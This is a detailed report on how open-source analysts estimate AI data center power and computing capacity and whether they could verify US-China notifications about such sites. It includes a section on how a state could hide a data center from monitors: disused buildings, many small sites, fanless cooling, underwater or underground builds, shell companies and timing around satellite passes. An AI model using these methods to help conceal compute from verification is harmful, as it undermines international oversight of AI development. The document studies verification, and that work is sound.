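# Open-source analysts as independent checkers of claims about frontier AI development

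## Notices between states and the outside analysts who might check them

Open-source intelligence is analysis of material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, building permits, company filings and news reports. In the past few years, research groups, consultancies, imagery firms and journalists have used it to estimate how much computing capacity AI companies have and how fast it is growing. Most of this work concerns data centers, the buildings that house the chips on which companies train and run AI models, because outsiders can see buildings but not software. The usual readers are investors, researchers and electricity planners. A government could also use this work in diplomacy, by comparing what a rival tells it about AI development with what outside analysts find.

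A notification is a statement by one government to another that a specified AI event has happened or is planned. For example, a government might tell a rival that a named data center on its own territory, with 500 megawatts (MW) of IT power, will start operating in the third quarter of next year. The recipient can check the place, size and date separately.

Notifications between states are meant to prevent surprises. If an intelligence service finds half a gigawatt of unannounced computing capacity in a rival's territory, its government has to guess what the capacity is for, and rivals seldom assume a harmless purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches because neither wanted a test to look like an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, sees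 a similar danger in accidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online on their own. If such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A notification is useful only to the extent that the recipient has reason to believe it. The sender chooses what to include and may gain by misleading, for example by overstating the 500 MW to look strong or understating it to avoid alarm. The recipient has its own spy satellites and other intelligence collection, which arms control specialists call national technical means, but it can rarely show what these have found without revealing how well they work. The sender, third countries and skeptics at home all have grounds to discount a finding they cannot inspect. Evidence that anyone could inspect and that neither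 government had produced would avoid some of these problems.

There is some reason to think that such evidence would add to official statements. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, compares announcements with images of two sites, the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The announcements did not fully match the activity visible on the ground, and the study concludes that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits and company publications alone. It proposes satellite imagery as one of several tools for verifying future AI agreements. Two sites are a small sample, though, and the statements came from companies, which have different motives from governments. The analyst who made the comparison had also worked on one of the tracking projects it discusses.

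### What the 500 megawatts refer to

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment in a data center. Facility power is the capacity needed for the whole site, including cooling and other overheads. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI's announcement of a public database of large AI sites, puts facility power at typically about 1.3 times IT power. This ratio is called peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE). Data center operators more often calculate PUE from energy consumed over a year, but peak PUE compares the most power that the whole site and its computing equipment can each draw.

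At a peak PUE of 1.3, the site in the example has about 650 MW of facility power. An analyst who measures the cooling plant and arrives at 650 MW has therefore confirmed the notice's figure of 500 MW for computing equipment. If the sender had written only "500 MW" and meant facility power, the computing equipment would have about 385 MW, nearly a quarter less. A notice that doesn't specify which kind of power it refers to is hard to check and can easily be disputed.

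Megawatts are also an imperfect guide to computing power, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. A site's real output depends on how its operator uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, has roughly 700,000 H100e and about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. At the same ratio, the invented site would have a little over 400,000 H100e, and more if its owner installed more efficient chips.

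The invented site would be large. In its November 2025 announcement, Epoch AI estimated that the leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e each, and that chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million H100e worldwide in the years before the announcement. The site's capacity would equal somewhat under 3 percent of that total. At the $44 billion per gigawatt of server power that Epoch AI gives as a typical capital cost, it would cost about $22 billion.

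### Corroborating, detecting and forecasting

A recipient might ask outside analysts for help with three different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of ability at another.

Corroboration means finding independent evidence that a declaration is true. It is the most tractable of the tasks because the sender has supplied the location, so the analyst only has to examine one site. In the example, an analyst would look for a finished building, a power supply and enough cooling equipment for a load of 650 MW. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that analysts often have little direct information about a site's power but can infer it from outdoor chillers and fans. The inference is rough, since Epoch AI says a unit's real cooling capacity can be as much as double or as little as half the estimate from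 its model, depending on fan speed.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing capacity, argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type and their electricity use from a picture. The Federation of American Scientists study concedes that satellites cannot observe hardware indoors, but makes the narrower claim that images can verify visible infrastructure and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity. If that is right, an analyst could confirm that a 500 MW site stands where the sender said it would, but would find it harder to confirm that its halls are full of working servers.

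Detection means finding a site or an activity that nobody has declared. The analyst has no address and must search a whole country. Sites above roughly 50 to 100 MW are easier to find because they cover a lot of ground and have recognizable equipment around them, whereas smaller ones may sit in ordinary buildings in cities. Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure for it to find, and that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. The difficulty matters for diplomacy because a government can be truthful in every notice it sends and still leave out a site, so corroborating the declared sites doesn't rule out undeclared ones.

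The date in the example notice is a forecast made by the party with the most control over the outcome. An outside analyst can assess whether the state of construction makes that date plausible. Epoch AI published forecasts of this kind in November 2025. It named the months of 2026 in which five American sites would probably reach one gigawatt of facility power. It expected Microsoft's Fairwater data center to open a first phase in March 2026 and to run in full by September 2027. For Meta's Hyperion, it gave January 2028 for the first phase and no completion date. Among the sites it tracked, the time from breaking ground to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, so the construction start date alone would be of little use for predicting the quarter in which a site reaches one gigawatt.

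A missed forecast is also poor evidence of bad faith. A late transformer can delay a data center by months, even if the sender gave the date honestly. Large data centers also open in stages, which companies do not always explain in their announcements, so "start operating" could refer to the first hall or to the full 500 MW. If the sender means the first hall and the analyst waits for the whole campus, the two will disagree for a year about an accurate notice. Once the third quarter has passed, the analyst has to corroborate the claim rather than forecast whether it will come true, and the wording matters even more.

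### Who the analysts are

The images analysts use are cheap by the standards of intelligence work. The Federation of American Scientists study prices commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and older or coarser images are free. As a result, a varied set of organizations has taken up the work, and they differ most in what they let others see.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, gives its data away. Besides the data center database, it maintains estimates of chip sales, chip ownership by company, and how much computing the leading AI developers use. According to *Frontier Data Centers* (2025), the database's documentation, anyone may download, reuse and republish the data with credit. The institute names the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as its audience. The open data is useful to a government that receives a notice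 because it and the sender could both open the same file, see which images and permits an entry is based on, and argue about the same numbers.

SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that covers the chip and data center industries, also has a data center model that draws on satellite imagery, but it sells access. Companies buy the model to forecast demand, follow construction, estimate energy use and watch competitors. Paying clients may get more detail than a free database offers. But a government that relied on the model in a dispute would be citing figures that the other side might be unable to examine.

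SynMax, a Houston firm, specializes in satellite imagery rather than AI. It sells data extracted from the images, mainly to energy and shipping customers, and has extended the method to construction sites, including data centers. Its customers want to know whether a project is on schedule, and the recipient of the example notice would want to know much the same thing. The public learns of such findings mainly through press coverage.

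Newsrooms publish for general readers. In October 2025, Business Insider used satellite images to illustrate the growth of American data centers, work that the Federation of American Scientists study describes as less detailed than traditional imagery analysis. But reporters can also talk to workers, neighbors and local officials, and learn things that satellites can't record. Much of what they print about capacity comes from the specialists. For example, 404 Media reported that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had cost $18 billion so far and used 691 MW, and both figures came from Epoch AI. A recipient who found the same number in a database and in the press might wrongly conclude that two sources had reached it independently.

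None of these analysts can easily tell what a data center is used for. AI developers rent computing capacity from other companies under terms that are sometimes secret, and Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At the end of November 2026, no published agreement required the United States or China to tell the other about a new data center, a training run or a finished model. They had a dialogue about AI and a plan for a communication channel, both of which concerned risks and incidents.

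The dialogue grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk about AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Officials held the first round in September within the existing trade consultations, according to the commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a second summit later that month, in Washington, the leaders formalized the dialogue and added the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the official wording. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China's State Council kept to "AI". Otherwise the two passages nearly match. In both, the two sides agree to exchange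 views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in or before November, and set up a bilateral channel for incidents. Neither passage defines an incident or mentions data centers, chips or computing capacity.

The White House did not say when the channel would start working or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested likely triggers: an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both triggers are incidents in which something has gone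 wrong, so they would not cover the planned opening of a data center.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate working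 session of the dialogue that month. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Observers disagree about how much further this can go. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren are more hopeful about modest arrangements. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, they recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. In their reading of the precedents, such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

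Even the incident channel would require domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for alerting the other country. Domestic reporting would be easier for notices about data centers. A company can hide a failed experiment from its government for some time, but a 500 MW site usually needs building permits and a grid connection, so officials know about it long before it opens.

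## How analysts find AI data centers, and how many they miss

An analyst abroad usually learns about a large data center later than local officials do, after someone nearby has noticed the construction. The delay hardly matters for the 500 MW site in the example notice, but it matters for any sites the sender left out. Whether outsiders would find omitted sites depends on how they search for data centers, and Epoch AI has described its procedure in the most detail.

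### From a newspaper story to a building in Mississippi

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the usual leads for finding data centers as company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other organizations' databases and Epoch AI's earlier work on computing clusters. The search rarely starts with a satellite image. Epoch AI's earlier work already included OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and another tracker, Aterio, reported the Goodnight data center. Free public databases can also help. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026) presents one, the Data Center Atlas, which maps American facilities and the systems that power them. Such listings vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. Epoch AI's staff also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part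 of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park.

The institute's account of a search in Mississippi shows the next steps. The New York Times had alerted its analysts to Amazon data centers in the state, and they read that some were in Madison County. They had no address, so they looked over the county in Google Earth and saw a large area of freshly cleared land.

For searches like this, Epoch AI also uses free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite program. Each pixel covers ten meters on a side, too coarse to show a cooling unit but fine enough to show a cleared field or a large new building. The images are also frequent and recent, so an analyst can look back through them to see roughly when the clearing began.

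When the analysts zoomed in on the cleared land, they found buildings that could have been data centers. To tell a data center from a warehouse or factory, an analyst needs a sharper image, with pixels of about 50 centimeters or less, and 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. Epoch AI buys such images from commercial archives or pays for a satellite to take new ones. It then looks for three features in combination:

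- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top;
- backup generators, which look like plain rectangular boxes in a row beside the building;
- a substation, which in the United States is usually a grey slab with boxes and cables on it.

In China, a building often covers a data center's substation, so analysts have to look for the cables coming out of the building. Another common mistake is to take a warehouse for a data center. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

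The analysts identified the buildings in Madison County by comparing them with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. This worked because Amazon's buildings resemble each other. Analysts would have less evidence if the site were a company's first, or if its builder changed the design every time.

A permit is often the best confirmation. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and Epoch AI says the application may include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of buildings planned. If a search of published images fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for permits and other documents, which often turn up a more precise address. This depends on local governments putting their records online, which varies between American counties and even more between countries.

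### Forty-five percent of the world's AI computing

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45 percent of deployed AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent. It compares the capacity of the sites it has listed with a world total based on its estimates of chip sales. Both quantities are uncertain, which helps explain the wide interval. The estimate implies that 55 percent of capacity was missing from the database, with an interval from 22 to 70 percent.

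When the database opened in November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 15 percent of the world total, 404 Media reported at the time. By mid-September 2026, coverage had reached 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. The list has since grown to 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, but the November 2026 estimate was only one point higher, at 45 percent. The newer sites are probably smaller than the very large ones added first, and the world total keeps rising as chipmakers deliver more chips.

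The other 55 percent is missing partly because of Epoch AI's choices and staff time, and partly because of limits on its ability to find sites. The institute gives priority to the largest sites, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and adds planned sites only once construction has started. A modest facility can therefore be missing even if its neighbors and electricity company know it well.

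The largest known gap in coverage is among sites below 100 MW, which news reports and other databases are less likely to mention. The 96 listed sites average about 157 MW of IT power each. A country that built 50 MW AI data centers would be harder to track than one that built 500 MW ones, even if it wasn't trying to hide them.

The other weakness is that most of the listed sites are in the United States, with five states (Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa) accounting for 36 of the 96. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the list, and the site with the fifth-largest IT power is now in Malaysia. In November 2026 it published a detailed report on Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center by that measure, which would be roughly 78,000 H100e. Outsiders can therefore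 examine at least some Chinese facilities, but one global percentage doesn't show how much of China's capacity they have found, which the US government would want to know. The percentage found in the United States, which the Chinese government would want to know, is probably higher.

### Searching without a lead

The analysts knew to search Madison County. A government worried about undeclared sites wants to know what analysts could find without knowing the county in advance.

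A Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst finds ordinary satellite images useful for following construction at a known site but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". New images are harder to obtain than old ones, and a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A finished data center changes little from month to month, so there is less to notice than during construction. Even the largest data centers can look like generic industrial buildings, and a substation next door may serve someone else. In some regions, clouds block the view for long periods. The study describes automated searching as mostly conceptual for now, since it would require a great many training images and a model that can tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

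Buying images to search all of China's roughly 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometer, the lowest price in the study, and the images would soon be out of date. Analysts would skip most of that area, but they would need some idea of where to look before deciding what to skip.

Sentinel-2 images are free, but they work best when construction turns green or farmed land into bare earth. Janosov's newsletter analysis, *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, used them to classify the land that these data centers replaced. The main type was cropland at 45 percent of the sites and already developed land at 40 percent. A new building on developed land may still show up, but no large patch of cleared countryside draws attention to it.

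Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory are more optimistic. In *How to Catch a GPU*, they conclude that sites of about 10 MW, which can hold about 10,000 H100e, are still mostly detectable with available methods if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

Their reasoning is based on cooling equipment. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but can fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a group of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 1 MW site typically uses an air-cooled chiller, as do hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW facility fits in a 12-meter container and uses air conditioning like that on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

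Analysts also have more candidates to check when they look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An organized group could check every site above 10 MW, but checking every site above 0.1 MW would be far more work. A list of either group would still miss buildings that nobody has identified as data centers.

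The 10 MW figure has little support, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single analysis, a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed every one below it, but there were only four of those, all between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The result shows how often the classifier recognizes a data center it is shown, but not how many ordinary buildings it would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. It is therefore compatible with the Federation of American Scientists' skepticism. Once analysts have a list of candidate buildings, they can probably use pictures to pick out the larger data centers, but pictures are much less useful for making the list.

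### How a data center could stay hidden

All of these estimates assume that the owner isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if owners actively conceal their facilities, hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The invented 500 MW site, at a little over 400,000 H100e, would be well above this range. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the uncertainty is large. *Additional research for Plan A*, which covers the modeling of secret AI projects for a scenario called Plan A, also reports that many team members had different intuitions about such projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

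The simplest approach is to use an existing building, as some small data centers do anyway. A disused factory would need no cleared land or new roof and might come with a large grid connection, but the owner would still have to get rid of the heat.

An owner could also divide the computing among many sites, in principle splitting 500 MW into fifty sites of 10 MW. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite images and open sources to help find hidden data centers. But they warn that the search is getting harder as decentralized training, which spreads the work over many smaller clusters, becomes more successful.

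Each additional site gives analysts another chance to discover the operation. If they had a 2 percent chance of finding each of the fifty sites, and the chances were independent, they would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. But a single 10 MW site looks like hundreds of legitimate ones, and finding it would not reveal the other forty-nine. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development, concludes, however, that a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion assumes an international agreement already in force, and no such agreement exists.

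Unusual cooling removes the feature analysts rely on most. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon presumably chose the design for commercial reasons, but someone trying to hide a data center could copy it. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space. Thermal cameras may also help. The imagery company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, useful signs of a working data center should be visible at that resolution.

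More extreme ways to hide a data center are to build it underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds underwater sites technically feasible for training runs on 100,000 H100e, but only under demanding conditions, because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Satellite monitoring of cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would have a good chance of detecting construction. A site already in operation would be much harder to detect, though maintenance visits might still reveal it. According to the same study, underground sites would be easier to maintain, could use off-grid power, and could be built in a way that looks like mining or civil works. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that methods for finding underground construction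 may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from other excavations.

More efficient chips help anyone hiding a data center, whatever method they use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site that stayed just under 10 MW could have about 2.5 times as much computing capacity after two years of replacing its hardware.

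A shell company, which exists mainly to hold property or sign contracts for someone else, hides a building's owner but not the building. If the shell company applies for the permits, a search of the records for the names of known AI developers won't find those permits. Even a permit that names the owner helps little if the analyst doesn't recognize the name. In a dispute between governments, a known building could therefore turn out to be an undeclared AI site that nobody had identified as one.

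Finally, an owner could schedule visible work for times when no satellite is overhead. Armed forces already do something similar. *Adapting to the PLA's Near Constant Satellite Surveillance*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes systems that warn commanders when foreign satellites are passing over. It reports that use of these systems is routinely high in China, arguably with success, and declining in the United States. The technique suits vehicles and troops, which can move or take cover, but a data center takes many months to build and stays in place. Timing could therefore hide a delivery of servers but would be very unlikely to hide a cooling plant.

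### What it proves when analysts find nothing

Suppose the recipient of the notice thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the sender also has a large undeclared site. If outside analysts search and report nothing, how much should that reassure the recipient?

The answer depends on the analysts' chance of finding the site if it exists. Epoch AI's central estimate of its coverage, 45 percent, can stand in for that chance. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a hidden site, and the analysts would find 45 of these and miss 55. They would also find nothing in the 900 situations without a hidden site, assuming they never mistake an ordinary building for one. That makes 955 empty searches, and a hidden site exists in 55 of them, or about 6 percent. If the starting probability is *p* and the chance of detection is *d*, the probability of a hidden site after an empty search is *p*(1 − *d*)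 / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

The table also shows the result for both ends of Epoch AI's interval, for a chance of only 5 percent, and for a recipient who starts out much more suspicious.

| Chance of detecting the site if it exists | Probability after silence, starting from 10% | Probability after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 49% |
| 30% | 7% | 41% |
| 45% | 6% | 35% |
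| 78% | 2% | 18% |

At the lower detection rates, a search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no hidden site exists. If the search had a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, a recipient who began by putting the chance of one at 10 percent would lower it to about 7 percent, a change too small to affect most decisions. If the search had a 45 percent chance of success, a recipient who began at 50 percent would still put the chance at about one in three.

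These figures are illustrative and probably too high, because coverage doesn't measure the chance of detecting a site that someone is hiding. Epoch AI found most sites in its database through announcements, news stories and public records, which an owner hiding a site would try to avoid. Coverage is also a share of computing capacity, so a few very large campuses raise it a great deal without making small sites easier to find. However, Epoch AI deliberately leaves out many small and older sites. Its chance of noticing a very large new site may well be higher than 45 percent if the owner takes no precautions, but this does little to reassure a recipient who is worried about hidden sites.

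Searching again may not help. Analysts who missed a site because it had no visible cooling will probably miss it next time for the same reason. If two searches were independent and each had a 45 percent chance of success, finding nothing in both would lower the 10 percent suspicion to about 3 percent. Lowering it from 10 percent to 1 percent with one search would require about a 91 percent chance of finding the site. That is above the top of Epoch AI's interval for coverage, even though most of the sites that interval covers are ones nobody is trying to hide.

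## Estimating power and computing capacity at a known site

Analysts checking the declared site already know where it is, so they need to find out whether it has 500 MW of IT power and how much computing that power supports. They can't read the site's electricity meter, but almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually stands outdoors.

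### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first has to identify the type of cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over a coil containing refrigerant, and from above it looks like a box with a grid of small fans. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water and has fewer, much larger fans. Air-cooled condensers can also have large fans, but they don't evaporate water. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so only their cooling towers are visible. Some sites use more than one type.

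The analyst then counts the cooling units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and each unit's floor space. Epoch AI compared features like these with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then used regression (fitting an equation to data) to predict a unit's cooling capacity from its appearance. The equation for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate model.

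According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the Memphis site had 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025, which could support 200 MW. That is about 1.7 MW per chiller. At the same rate, the 500 MW site in the notice would need about 300 chillers.

Two formulas turn the count into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power supplies and lighting give off heat as well as the IT equipment, so a site's cooling capacity is somewhat larger than its IT power, though smaller than its facility power. The cooling overhead, which is the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power, therefore lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

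Epoch AI's default peak PUE is 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large computing networks) and 1.4 for other operators. Epoch changes the value if it has evidence about a particular site. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09, but peak PUE is higher because sites need more cooling on hot days. For the site in the notice, the same computing equipment would give an estimated facility power of 600 MW with the hyperscaler default and 700 MW with the other.

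### From megawatts to chips, and back

To convert power into computing capacity, the analyst needs to know which chips the site uses. Epoch AI usually infers this from its estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. For example, if a Microsoft data center was running by the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes it uses Nvidia's B200. Some of the ownership estimates come from Epoch AI's own analysis of data centers, which could make the reasoning circular, but Epoch AI says that for this step it uses only ownership data that is independent of that analysis.

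The number of chips then follows from the IT power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's power rating for one chip. The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as its ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would then account for 1,740 watts of IT power, and a 500 MW site could run about 287,000 of them.

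The last step converts the chips into H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The number at the end is the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI chose 8-bit performance because, as far as it knows, most training runs for frontier models use that format. Companies more often use other formats when they run finished models for customers, so H100e is a less direct measure of sites that mostly do this.

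If the analyst knows how many chips a site has, the calculation can run in the other direction:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can seldom use it, because companies seldom publish chip counts. Colossus 2 is an exception. SpaceX described the site's first group of chips in its S-1, the filing a company makes in the United States before it first sells shares to the public, as about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took this phrase to mean the power of the AI servers alone and multiplied by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power.

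Later groups brought the total to at least 830 MW of server power by June 2026, or 946 MW of IT power. Epoch AI compared this with the equipment visible outdoors. The cooling equipment was enough for about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines for about 900 MW, both within about 10 percent of the figure based on the filing. But this was not a blind test, because the analysts did not publish their estimate before seeing the company's numbers.

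Chip counts can also mislead. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 B200s. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. An analyst who counted 50,000 GB200s instead would estimate twice the site's actual computing capacity.

### Checking the estimates at Omaha and Abilene

Epoch AI cites Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, as a case where its cooling model was almost exactly right. For a building there with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Epoch AI compared this with a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute from a permit document. By industry convention, three gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat. The flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, less than 1 percent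 above the model's result.

However, the draft permit from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) assigns that flow to 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells that can each circulate 5,160 gallons per minute. Seven towers would therefore handle half the flow and remove about 106 MW of heat. If the model's 210.5 MW refers to the seven towers in the picture, it is about twice their capacity under the permit. If it refers to all 14, the figures do match and the caption is wrong.

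The caption is more likely to be wrong. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at 79 MW of IT power, and a building of that size would not need 210 MW of cooling. At a peak PUE of 1.2, its facility power would be about 95 MW, which is much closer to 106 MW. However, a flow rate in a permit is a design maximum, not a measurement of the heat the towers remove.

Finding the permit also took some knowledge of who was behind the site. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Public Notice* lists the applicant as Westwood Solutions LLC, so an analyst who searched only for Google's name might have missed the permit.

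Epoch AI compared six sources on power at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Some were direct reports of the site's capacity, and others were results from Epoch AI's own cooling and chip models. They gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The highest figure is 37 percent above the lowest, which is fairly good agreement for methods that can fail in different ways. For example, a mistake in counting chillers would not affect a company's own statement. The agreement is less reassuring if several of the direct reports come from the same announcement.

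An accurate power estimate for each building doesn't show how many buildings are running. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction to the Abilene timeline on April 22, 2026, after a post by Oracle, OpenAI's partner at the site, implied that only 200 MW was operational. By Epoch AI's estimate, that meant about 300 MW of facility power, or two buildings. Epoch AI had expected the site to reach 600 MW on April 1 and moved the date to late May. For three weeks, its figure for the site was about twice the real one, even though its estimate for each building may have been accurate.

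Electrical equipment offers a rougher check. At the first Colossus site, the local utility had listed one planned substation at 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists study inferred that another substation of about the same size could also supply 150 MW. The utility's announcement of a further 150 MW supported this inference, although the first substation was supplying 142 MW. Substations show only how much power a site can draw from the grid, and Colossus also had gas turbines.

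Air permits often list the number and size of a site's backup generators. Operators often install enough to cover peak power, but Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than that, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Epoch's cost estimates can't be used to check power, because it calculates them by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt.

### How large the errors are

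Epoch AI publishes several error figures, which measure different things. The widest is the factor of two already mentioned, which comes from manufacturers' specifications for cooling units. With that error, a site estimated at 500 MW could be anywhere from 250 to 1,000 MW. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

It has obtained the actual cooling capacity in only two cases, and it calls its estimates for both near-perfect. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, particularly if Omaha is one of them.

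At other sites, Epoch AI had to compare the model with uncertain reference values, such as IT power estimated from a chip count. The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of those values. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, after finding larger errors at first, so the errors at a new site could well be larger than this range suggests.

The most useful figure for a government is a broader one from Epoch AI's additional analysis, which suggests that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If the estimate is 500 MW, there is an 80 percent chance that the true value lies between 357 and 700 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* repeats the factor of 1.4 and advises readers to treat individual site figures as approximate.

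The range was even wider at the first Colossus site. The Federation of American Scientists study reports that Epoch AI's estimates there ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and that the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The study counts this as agreement because 300 MW is within the range, but 220 or 480 MW would also have counted.

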